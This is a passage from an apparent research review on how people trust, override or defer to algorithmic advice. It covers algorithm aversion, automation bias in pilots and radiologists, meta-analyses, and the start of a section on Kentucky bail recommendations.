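The kind of error an automated aid makes can affect how much people trust it. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in the human factors study *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had people search for targets on a screen with an automated aid. Some aids erred on targets that were easy to spot, and others only on difficult ones. People whose aid had failed on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult targets, where they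 most needed help.

Mistakes on easy cases can mislead people about how well a statistical model handles hard ones, although it is natural and reasonable to judge a colleague by them. A risk score may leave out a fact that any officer would notice, such as the former partner being in hospital, and still weigh the twenty facts it does use better than the officer can. An officer who sees one such failure may start to discount the score in cases where nothing is missing.

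False alarms may also do more damage than misses. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated system monitored equipment for them. They performed worse when the system was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. Frequent false alarms made them respond less to the alarm and trust the system less when it was silent, while misses mainly had the second effect. But Madhavan and colleagues found that misses and false alarms on easy targets had similar effects, so the difference may depend on the task.

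Bail judges would rarely notice false alarms because, like the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, they see only some of the outcomes. But a judge does hear when a defendant with a low score is released and commits a robbery. She might therefore lose trust in low scores while still trusting high ones, which she can't check.

### Being allowed to adjust the forecasts

People who worry about a model's errors might accept it if they could correct some of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; final version 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 participants in a laboratory to forecast how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it,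 and when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47% chose a model that they couldn't alter. The share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was five, and 68% when it was two. An adjustment of two percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, and people allowed that much used only 1.3 on average, so they seemed to want some say in the result. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), a law review article, begins its list of the causes of aversion with a desire for agency.

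In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered people forecasts from an earlier participant with no special expertise, rather than from an algorithm. People were again more willing to use the forecasts when they could modify them. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be reluctance to be bound by any adviser, human or machine, that is sure to make mistakes.

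An officer who can change a risk level is in a similar position to the participants who could adjust the model. The experiments suggest that she would accept such a system more readily than one she couldn't override, but not that she would accept nearly all of its recommendations. In an earlier draft of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who chose the model on the condition that they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts overruled 8.5 on average, or 43%. In another experiment in the draft, 1,040 online workers did the airline task, and those who chose the model on the same condition overruled 7.4 of the 20 forecasts, or 37%.

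These rates are much higher than at the agencies whose staff follow nearly every recommendation, but the comparison is imperfect. Moving a forecast from 62 to 60 counted as overruling it, whereas an officer's override has to change the decision or the risk category. Still, the changes were often large. On the maths task, people who changed a forecast typically moved it by about 12 percentiles. So people can agree to use a tool and still not accept what it recommends in each case.

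Letting people change a model's forecasts can cancel the benefit of getting them to use it. In the airline experiment, the option to overrule 10 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but this group's forecasts were no more accurate on average than those of people offered the fixed model. Some of those who used the model changed its forecasts a great deal, and those who turned it down forecast especially badly. Limiting the size of each change led to more accurate forecasts, though the improvement over the fixed model was small enough that chance might explain it.

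Another group in the maths experiment was not asked to choose. They saw the model's forecast for each student before entering their own and could use it as they liked, which is closer to how officers receive scores. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the number they saw first. If so, just seeing a model's forecast can influence people, including some who would have rejected the model if asked to choose.

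Being able to adjust a model's forecasts also appears to soften the effect of seeing it err. In a further experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how well they had done. Some had to use the model's forecasts unaltered, while others could adjust them to some extent. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose to use it again. An officer who can override a score might therefore keep using it after mistakes that would make her abandon a score she had to follow.

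Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task and asked whether people would also be more willing to use a model if they understood it. Their 280 online participants used facts such as the weather and the time of day to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Some saw graphs of how the model used each fact. All participants learned that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average.

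Participants were again more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it. When they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. The graphs made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the model if they saw them and 60.2% if they didn't. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. They also didn't check whether people studied the graphs.

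The bicycle experiment also shows why changing a model's output isn't always a sign of aversion. Of the 280 participants, 68 predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Some of them were apparently correcting its mistakes. Bohlen and colleagues measured performance by people's errors because measuring distance from the model's predictions would have penalized useful corrections.

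### Oneself or another person

Most of the participants described so far chose between a model and their own judgment. To find out how much of their reluctance was about the model itself, researchers need to compare the model with other people's judgment, as Logg and colleagues did in several experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice under different labels, and could then revise their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Participants also relied more on advice labeled as algorithmic when predicting hit songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected participants to prefer the human advice.

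Participants' preference for algorithms was weaker when they could rely on themselves. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but didn't show participants any forecasts beforehand. 88% of people bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.8 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, but people rated their own estimate at 2.9 and another participant's at 2.5. The 22-point gap in bets therefore seems to reflect how highly people think of their own judgment.

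Dietvorst and colleagues found the same kind of gap, though only by comparing separate experiments. Their participants were more likely to bet on the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own. But overconfidence can't explain all of their results, because seeing the model's forecasts also lowered the share of participants who bet on it by about 24 percentage points when the alternative was a stranger, whom they had no personal reason to favour.

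These two experiments make the conflict between aversion and appreciation look smaller. People who haven't seen an algorithm's record tend to prefer its judgment to a stranger's and, less strongly, to their own. After seeing it err, many switch away from it. Neither finding implies that people accept nearly everything an algorithm recommends.

### Who is presented as the expert

Hou and Jung (2021) offer another way to reconcile the two findings. In *Who is the Expert?*, they argue that people's preference depends on how researchers describe the human and the algorithm, because the descriptions suggest which is more competent. They produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another by changing only these descriptions.

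The wording of other experiments fits this argument. Logg and colleagues compared advice from "an algorithm" with advice from "another participant", who could be anyone. In an experiment by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined they were patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Someone who follows the adviser that seems better qualified would choose the algorithm in the first case and the doctor in the second. Logg and colleagues object to comparisons with doctors because nobody has established how much weight a single expert's advice deserves.

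But descriptions can't explain the effect of seeing errors. Dietvorst and colleagues gave all their participants the same flattering description of the model, and those who had seen its forecasts still abandoned it more often than those who hadn't. A description probably shapes people's initial opinion, which they revise if they see results.

At work, the employer usually describes the algorithm to staff. A police ministry that introduces a risk score as a validated instrument presents the score as the expert. This endorsement could make officers more likely to follow the score because they believe it is accurate, even if they don't fear blame. Officers' own estimates of the risk would help researchers distinguish this effect from that of a penalty for deviating from the score.

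### The average across studies

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimate the net effect of aversion and appreciation. One of them, *Not All AI is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combines 440 effect sizes and finds an average of d = −0.21, which means that people's average response to AI was 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than their average response to a human. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person responding to the AI in about 56 of every 100 such pairs.

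On average, people are slightly averse to algorithms. The size of this aversion depends partly on how researchers design their studies, so a different mix of experiments would have produced a different average. Some of the less favourable responses may be justified, where the AI was less accurate than the human.

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) use more than 160 studies to explain when people prefer AI and when they are averse to it. They conclude that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require personal treatment. If either condition isn't met, people tend to prefer the human.

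The need for personal treatment may help explain why, in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model's share fell more in the student task than in the airline task. In the student task, participants rated humans better than the model at treating each case individually. In the airline task, they rated the two about equal or the model slightly better. Other differences between the tasks could also be responsible, including that the model outperformed people by more in the airline task.

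This makes it harder to explain why officers in some agencies comply with risk scores. Predicting whether a man will attack his former partner seems to call for individual attention, so on Qin and colleagues' account, officers should resist a score. Personal treatment may matter more to the woman whose case it is than to an officer with many other files to process. Officers may also prefer their own judgment but comply for other reasons.

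### From students to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. In the first student experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's ten forecasts and $1.38 using their own, so rejecting the model cost them about 40 cents. People who make similar decisions every day, with serious consequences, might behave differently. If professionals were more willing than students to follow algorithms, the research on algorithm aversion would not conflict with the research on compliance bias.

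An experiment by Logg and colleagues suggests that professionals rely less on algorithms than lay people do. It compared 301 online workers with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and estimated the probability of three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then received advice from a person or group of forecasters, or from an algorithm. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

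The professionals' reluctance made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the online workers were more accurate than the professionals when it came from the algorithm. The comparison is based on three events, and the algorithm's advice was poor for one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and one imposed them days before the deadline. The professionals were also older than the online workers and nearly all men, so expertise may not be the only cause of the difference.

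Older studies found similar results. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result.

*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that experts evaluating investments were more likely to accept an AI's advice against investing than its advice to invest. They believed that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and can't easily write down, and that an AI couldn't use it. When the AI recommended investing, they looked harder at the qualities they thought it had missed and often came to a different view. They didn't treat human advice this way, which suggests that loss aversion wasn't the cause.

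The investment experts could resemble bail judges who follow recommendations to jail more readily than recommendations to release, but the experts acted on doubts about the AI's ability rather than because of a penalty for overriding it. If judges have similar doubts, telling them what information the algorithm uses might change their decisions, even if they still had to answer for every override.

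Surveys also give little reason to think that professionals naturally defer to algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. In another survey they cite, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists said they used algorithms when making predictions about patients. The surveys don't show whether these people had seen an algorithm fail or had never tried one.

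Many of the forecasters and psychologists in these surveys were free not to use an algorithm at all. In an agency where a score appears on every case, all staff receive the advice, so the records include people who would never have asked for it. When a psychologist decides not to use an algorithm, there is no recorded recommendation for her to override. The literatures may therefore differ partly because only some of the people studied could refuse the tool. Researchers can test this by giving professionals advice they didn't ask for.

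## Experiments where professionals receive advice on every case

To test whether professionals follow bad advice, researchers can give them cases with known answers and attach a wrong recommendation to a few, while leaving the evidence against it visible. An agency's files seldom record which recommendations were wrong, so they don't allow the same test. To measure how much professionals defer to the advice, researchers also need people to decide the same cases without it.

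### Planting a wrong recommendation

The best-known experiment of this kind, Mosier, Palmer and Degani's *Electronic Checklists* (1992), simulated an engine shutdown in a flight simulator and compared crews using two types of electronic checklist with crews using a paper one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that when the automated checklist advised pilots with an engine on fire to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, 75% did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

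These percentages may come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), by two of the same three researchers, describes a test of two electronic checklists and a paper one with twelve crews from a single airline. If the engine fire was part of that simulation and four crews used each checklist, then 75% means three crews and 25% means one. Even if the checklists made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in four.

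Mosier and colleagues also compared crews working from a checklist with crews working from memory. They concluded that working from memory discourages crews from gathering information, as does a checklist that encourages them to rely on its own display of the aircraft's state. Since a pilot working from memory isn't deferring to a machine, the danger may lie in any routine that lets a crew act without looking at the instruments.

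Skitka measured responses to correct advice, wrong advice and no advice in the same experiment, though with 80 students rather than pilots. Each student completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

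| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it, on the same events |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction (88 events) | responded correctly to 94% | responded correctly to 82% |
| Stayed silent (6 events) | missed 41% | missed 3% |
| Gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | followed 65% | no instruction to follow |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 89 compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was right so often. On these figures, the aid would have had to fail on more than about a fifth of events to do more harm than good, assuming that students kept relying on it as much.

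The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Doctors make similar mistakes even without a second task to distract them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 45%.

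Everyone in that experiment read the mammograms with a suggestion from the AI, so we can't tell from the large drop how many ratings the AI changed. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate correctly even without it. But when radiologists with decades of practice rate fewer than half of them correctly, it's hard to argue that they ignore algorithms.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with advice from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors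 lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases with flawed advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which evidently didn't protect them. This trial also had no group without advice.

### Whether people looked at the evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, which they regard as negligence, a person follows an automated cue without consulting available evidence against it. In the strong kind, which they regard as deference, the person knows of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. For example, a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine on an automated cue shows weak automation bias if he never looked at the instruments, and strong automation bias if he read them and discounted them.

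Compliance bias is closer to the strong form, because it concerns information the professional already has, which excludes a gauge she didn't look at. Most planted-error experiments record only the final response, so their results don't show whether people followed the advice despite contrary information or never saw that information. The students who followed wrong instructions while tracking a target with a joystick may have been too busy to check.

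Being busy can't fully explain automation bias. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it among people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in an image or interpreting a heart trace. Beliefs about computers may matter more when checking is easy. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, participants could easily see all the information, and those who thought computers made better decisions were much more likely to comply with wrong advice. In later work, where checking took more attention, that belief was only weakly related to errors.

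Holding people accountable for their decisions might encourage them to check automated advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in a 1998 study with pilots of aircraft that have computerised cockpits. They varied how accountable they held the pilots for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This correlation might reflect conscientiousness, since a careful pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check.

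The pilots were accountable for their overall performance, not only for errors made against advice, so the study is not evidence about a deviation penalty.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to recall cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Similarly, an officer who says she weighed the evidence and agreed with the risk score may sincerely believe she made a check that she never made.

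### Professionals who gain little from good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their performance on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists therefore did not simply defer to the AI, which would have made them about as accurate as it was.

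Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is algorithm aversion in the sense used here. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own readings as independent, although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raises the AI's predicted probability of it, she counts this as two pieces of evidence when there is mostly one, and becomes too confident. The AI's prediction can therefore sway her too much when it matches her own view and too little when it doesn't.

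A difference between the tasks may explain why the mammography experiment seems to contradict this. Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to choose a category from a short scale, and they could copy the suggested one. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gave probabilities and had to combine the AI's with their own. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that fits this explanation. It reports more automation bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's own analysis. Nobody has compared the two formats using the same radiologists and images, and the experiments also differed in how often the advice was wrong.

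Experience also affects whether professionals follow advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. The experienced national security forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues also made less use of advice. But experience doesn't always protect against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 cockpit study, experienced pilots missed more of the problems that the automation failed to flag than inexperienced pilots did.

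### Civil servants after a scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no special deference to algorithms in any of their three survey experiments in the Netherlands. The first two involved 605 and 904 citizens, and the third involved 1,345 civil servants. The second experiment also varied the ethnic background of the person being judged. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about that person's group, and this effect was about the same for algorithmic and human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An agency's record of accepted recommendations can therefore include cases where officials followed their own prejudice rather than deferring to the advice.

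The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. Shortly before the experiment, the Dutch had learned that their tax authorities had used an algorithm with nationality as one of its predictors, and that officials' decisions on childcare benefits had discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the third experiment differed from the second in both participants and timing.

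The scandal might also have changed what civil servants expected to be blamed for. After a public outcry over officials who trusted an algorithm, following one could look riskier than overriding it. If so, the same people might have deferred more a few years earlier. The experiment can't test this, and its participants faced no consequences for bad choices.

### Experience, ability and aversion

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied IT support staff at a large Indian technology company doing something close to their normal work. These staff spend about a quarter of their day resolving requests such as password resets or server access. The company has more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. It had built a tool that compares the text of a request with the instructions and lists the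 closest matches. A worker picks one and checks settings such as the server address, and the tool carries out the steps.

The company had 154 staff resolve requests in a four-hour session. Most received the same four problems twice, with small changes, once to resolve by hand and once with the tool. Nobody told the staff that the tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, or that the right instructions were always somewhere on its list.

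Overall, they resolved about as many requests with the tool as without it. This average hid a difference between workers:

- Those with up to three years' experience did worse with the tool than by hand.
- Those with a moderate amount did significantly better with it.
- Those with ten years or more did about the same either way.

Allen and Choudhury attribute this pattern to two effects of experience. Experience makes people better at judging whether a suggestion is right, though each extra year adds less, and it also makes them more averse to taking advice. The improvement in judgment outweighs the aversion for newer staff, but the aversion is the stronger effect for veterans.

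Both the newest and the most experienced workers often rejected correct suggestions, mainly by "releasing" a request, or setting it aside for someone to resolve by hand later. The newest workers released harder requests, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. The most experienced workers released requests that were no harder than the rest. Workers with more experience were also more likely to resolve the requests they attempted, so the most experienced workers seem to have been able to use the tool but chosen not to.

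This evidence about motives is weaker than the main comparison. The company could randomize the order of the tasks but not people's experience, and it gave senior staff different requests from junior staff. The main pattern held among middle-ranking staff, who all received requests from the same pool. But the analysis of released requests compares different workers, and Allen and Choudhury describe it as exploratory.

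In interviews, new workers said they released requests because they didn't know enough to evaluate the tool's suggestion, and that resolving a request by hand was easier than repairing the tool's mistake. Experienced workers knew what could go wrong. The tool showed only a short label for each solution, and they worried that running one might bring down connected systems. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience. They believed they would have to answer for any damage, and that junior colleagues didn't think about this.

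Accountability therefore pushed these veterans away from the algorithm. They feared being wrong after following advice, whereas the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model fears being wrong after going against it. A police officer whose ministry endorses a risk score probably shares the judge's fear, but a senior engineer responsible for a server does not, because nobody would accept "the tool suggested it" as an excuse for an outage.

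The tool also made refusing easy. To accept a suggestion, a worker had to select it, check the settings and run it, whereas releasing a request took no further work during the session. In many agencies, by contrast, the recommendation stands unless the professional writes a justification for changing it. Allen and Choudhury did not vary the effort required to refuse, so they can't say how much of the refusal came from the screen's design. The design may explain much of it, particularly among new staff who were unsure what to do.

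### Before or after a first judgment, and as a default

Some researchers have varied how they present advice while keeping its content the same. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with the help of an AI. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record provisional findings before seeing them.

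Participants who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether or not it was right. They also found it less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording their findings first didn't make the task take longer.

The radiologists who saw the AI's findings first may have anchored on them, or those who answered first may have become attached to their own answers. Those who answered first agreed less with both good and bad advice, so the order changed how much radiologists relied on the AI but didn't make them better at spotting its errors. If an agency asked its officers to judge each case before seeing the advice, they would probably override it more often, but this evidence gives no reason to expect the extra overrides to be correct.

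The order might also explain part of the difference between the literatures, because measuring weight on advice requires people to make an estimate before they see the advice, while officers usually see the score first. But 19 people is a small sample for estimating the size of this effect.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied a setup closer to a default. In their online experiment, 292 people chose whether a prediction should come from an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the prediction, while others could monitor and adjust it. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its output. But those who could adjust it were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, and their final decisions were less accurate than if they had left the recommendations unchanged.

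The second result matters for agencies that rely on staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The participants' few overrides tended not to fall on the worst recommendations; if they had, the low override rate would have been harmless. However, the participants were not professionals and had no information about the cases beyond what the algorithm had. An officer who has interviewed someone may know why that person's score is wrong. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a default. To do that, researchers would have to compare a recommendation that stands unless someone changes it with an identical one that someone has to select.

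### When the system sometimes gives no advice

McLaughlin and Spiess used theory to propose that an algorithm should withhold some recommendations. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react when an AI does so. They recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 455 who passed their checks. Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

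The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the series. These participants had read that the AI would make recommendations when it judged that its input would help, but the researchers picked those two decisions at random, so whether advice appeared was unrelated to the case. Everyone received good advice on the last two decisions.

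On those last two decisions, the AI always recommended something other than the participant's first choice, so the share of people who switched measures how often they deferred to the AI. That share varied mainly with how participants rated their own financial skills.

| Participants | AI advised every time | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by self-rated skill | 38% switched | 53% switched |
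| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

Participants who rated themselves as experts followed the AI more if it had sometimes given no advice. Everyone else followed it slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy on their first choices didn't predict how they reacted to the missing advice, so the reaction depended on how skilled they believed they were.

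Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears confident people out. They compared self-rated experts who received AI advice on every case with others whose AI could withhold it, looking at decisions on which the experts had first chosen badly. Early in the series, both groups took the advice about 60% of the time. Once the second group's AI could withhold advice, the experts who still received it every time took it on 41% of such decisions, and the second group on 67%. The first group's decline might be due to chance, but the gap between the groups at the end probably isn't.

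The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained than when it never did (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which switching differed.

Disagreement is one possible explanation. On the two decisions where one AI was silent, the other always recommended something different from the participant's choice, even when that choice was just as good. People who think highly of their own judgment might resent this. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who had encountered more disagreement did not later accept less advice, but with only 115 self-rated experts in the whole experiment, they could have missed a moderate effect.

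These participants were confident members of the public, and professionals usually have better grounds for their confidence. If bail judges reacted the same way, a risk tool that made a recommendation for every defendant would slowly lose its influence over the most experienced judges. If agency records still showed near-total acceptance year after year, the explanation would have to be something other than belief in the tool, such as a default or a penalty.

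### Sought and imposed advice

An abstaining AI determines when the user receives advice. If the user chooses instead, she might treat the advice differently. By asking, she has admitted that she could use the advice, so she may feel foolish if she then ignores it. She may see advice she didn't ask for as interference.

Simple comparisons between professionals who receive advice on every case and those who request it are misleading, because people who ask for advice differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical agency with 100 officers, 40 follow a risk score 60% of the time when it contradicts their own judgment, and the other 60 follow it 30% of the time. Requesting the score doesn't change how often any officer follows it. If every case comes with a score, the officers follow 42% of the scores that contradict them. If the score appears only on request, and only the first 40 officers ask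 for it, the agency will record a rate of 60%. A researcher who compared the two rates would wrongly conclude that asking for advice makes people follow it more, when the rate is higher only because it leaves out the 60 officers who follow the score less often.

The arrangement would still matter to the public. A score shown on every case changes 42% of the decisions on which officers would have disagreed with it, but only 24% when officers have to ask for it, because 60 of them never do. Optional advice can therefore have less influence overall even if the officers who see it defer to it more often.

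To isolate the effect of asking, a researcher would first record which officers would request the score, then randomly assign all officers to receive it either on request or automatically. She would compare the would-be askers in the two groups. If those who had to request the score followed it 60% of the time and those who received it automatically followed it 45% of the time, asking would account for 15 percentage points. The researcher should record whether officers want advice on each case, because they ask when they are unsure, and unsure officers are easier to persuade however they receive the advice.

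No experiment described here gave professionals advice on every case. The nearest evidence comes from members of the public. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 online participants make decisions about food with help from an AI whose advice was sometimes wrong. Some saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, make their own decision first, or wait for the advice to appear.

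Together, the obstacles reduced the share of wrong recommendations that people followed. People also liked these designs less, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. This result suggests that people follow advice less blindly when it is given on request. But people chose whether to click, so the result combines those who never saw the wrong advice with those who saw it and may have judged it more carefully because they had asked for it.

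Whether advice is imposed evidently doesn't determine how people respond to it. The company assigned the IT staff to use the tool on some requests and not others, so none of them had sought its advice, and many of the veterans rejected it. The students with the monitoring aid had not asked for it either, but they followed most of its wrong instructions.

### What the experiments leave out

None of the people in these experiments could be sued or dismissed for a wrong answer. The radiologists read images of patients whose diagnoses were already known, and proctors had written the IT requests for the experiment. The veterans' worries about crashing a server came from their ordinary work. These conditions probably weaken both the motive to follow advice for self-protection and the motive to check it. The stronger effect will depend on the profession, so the results may overstate compliance in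 some fields and understate it in others.

The error rate was also artificial. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, because researchers need enough errors to analyse. Professionals who see a bad recommendation only once in a few hundred cases have less reason to stay alert, and might miss a larger share of them. But someone who uses a system for years can learn which kinds of case it handles badly, if she finds out how those cases turned out, while a radiologist who sees 40 images in one experiment can't.

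Most of the experiments lasted a few hours at most. Allen and Choudhury looked for signs that workers were learning to trust the tool and found no difference between experience levels, which is unsurprising after four hours. Reliance can change considerably over longer periods. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Lebovitz and colleagues' field study of radiologists using AI tools at work. In two of the three departments, the radiologists found dealing with the AI's output so burdensome that they stopped using it in their final judgments.

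Those radiologists were able to stop following the advice. An employer can make that difficult by counting overrides or requiring a supervisor to approve them, and no experiment described here reproduced such a rule. At the technology company, managers strongly encouraged staff to volunteer for the test, but staff knew it was meant to evaluate the tool, and nobody expected them to accept its suggestions. To measure the effect of penalizing overrides, researchers would have to vary the penalty. Courts may in effect do this to working judges when they add an official recommendation to a risk score or remove one.

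## Bail and detention decisions when official recommendations were added or removed

In June 2011, Kentucky began giving bail judges recommendations alongside the risk scores they could already see. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to estimate how much a recommendation alone affects judges' decisions.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then had a few minutes to set bail. She could demand money, and a defendant who couldn't pay stayed in jail, or she could release him without demanding any, which Albright calls lenient bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't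 pay his $7,500 bail.

The officer calculated a risk score by adding up points for the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, most of them about criminal history. For example, a pending case added seven points and an earlier felony conviction one. Judges heard only whether the total, which could range from 0 to 24, was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more).

Kentucky's legislature responded to large growth in the state's jail and prison population with a law that took effect on 8 June 2011. The law recommended lenient bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The points and levels used to score risk stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough.

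The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of defendants had a low or moderate score, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of those below 14.

### Two ways of measuring the effect

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011, when Kentucky last adjusted the points, to June 2013, just before it adopted a different tool. The same law required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so she left those offences out to keep cases before and after it comparable.

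She first compared the change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general turn against money bail. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail. She estimates that the law raised that share by 15 to 17 percentage points, or about 50%. The two groups' rates had moved in parallel before the law, but she had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

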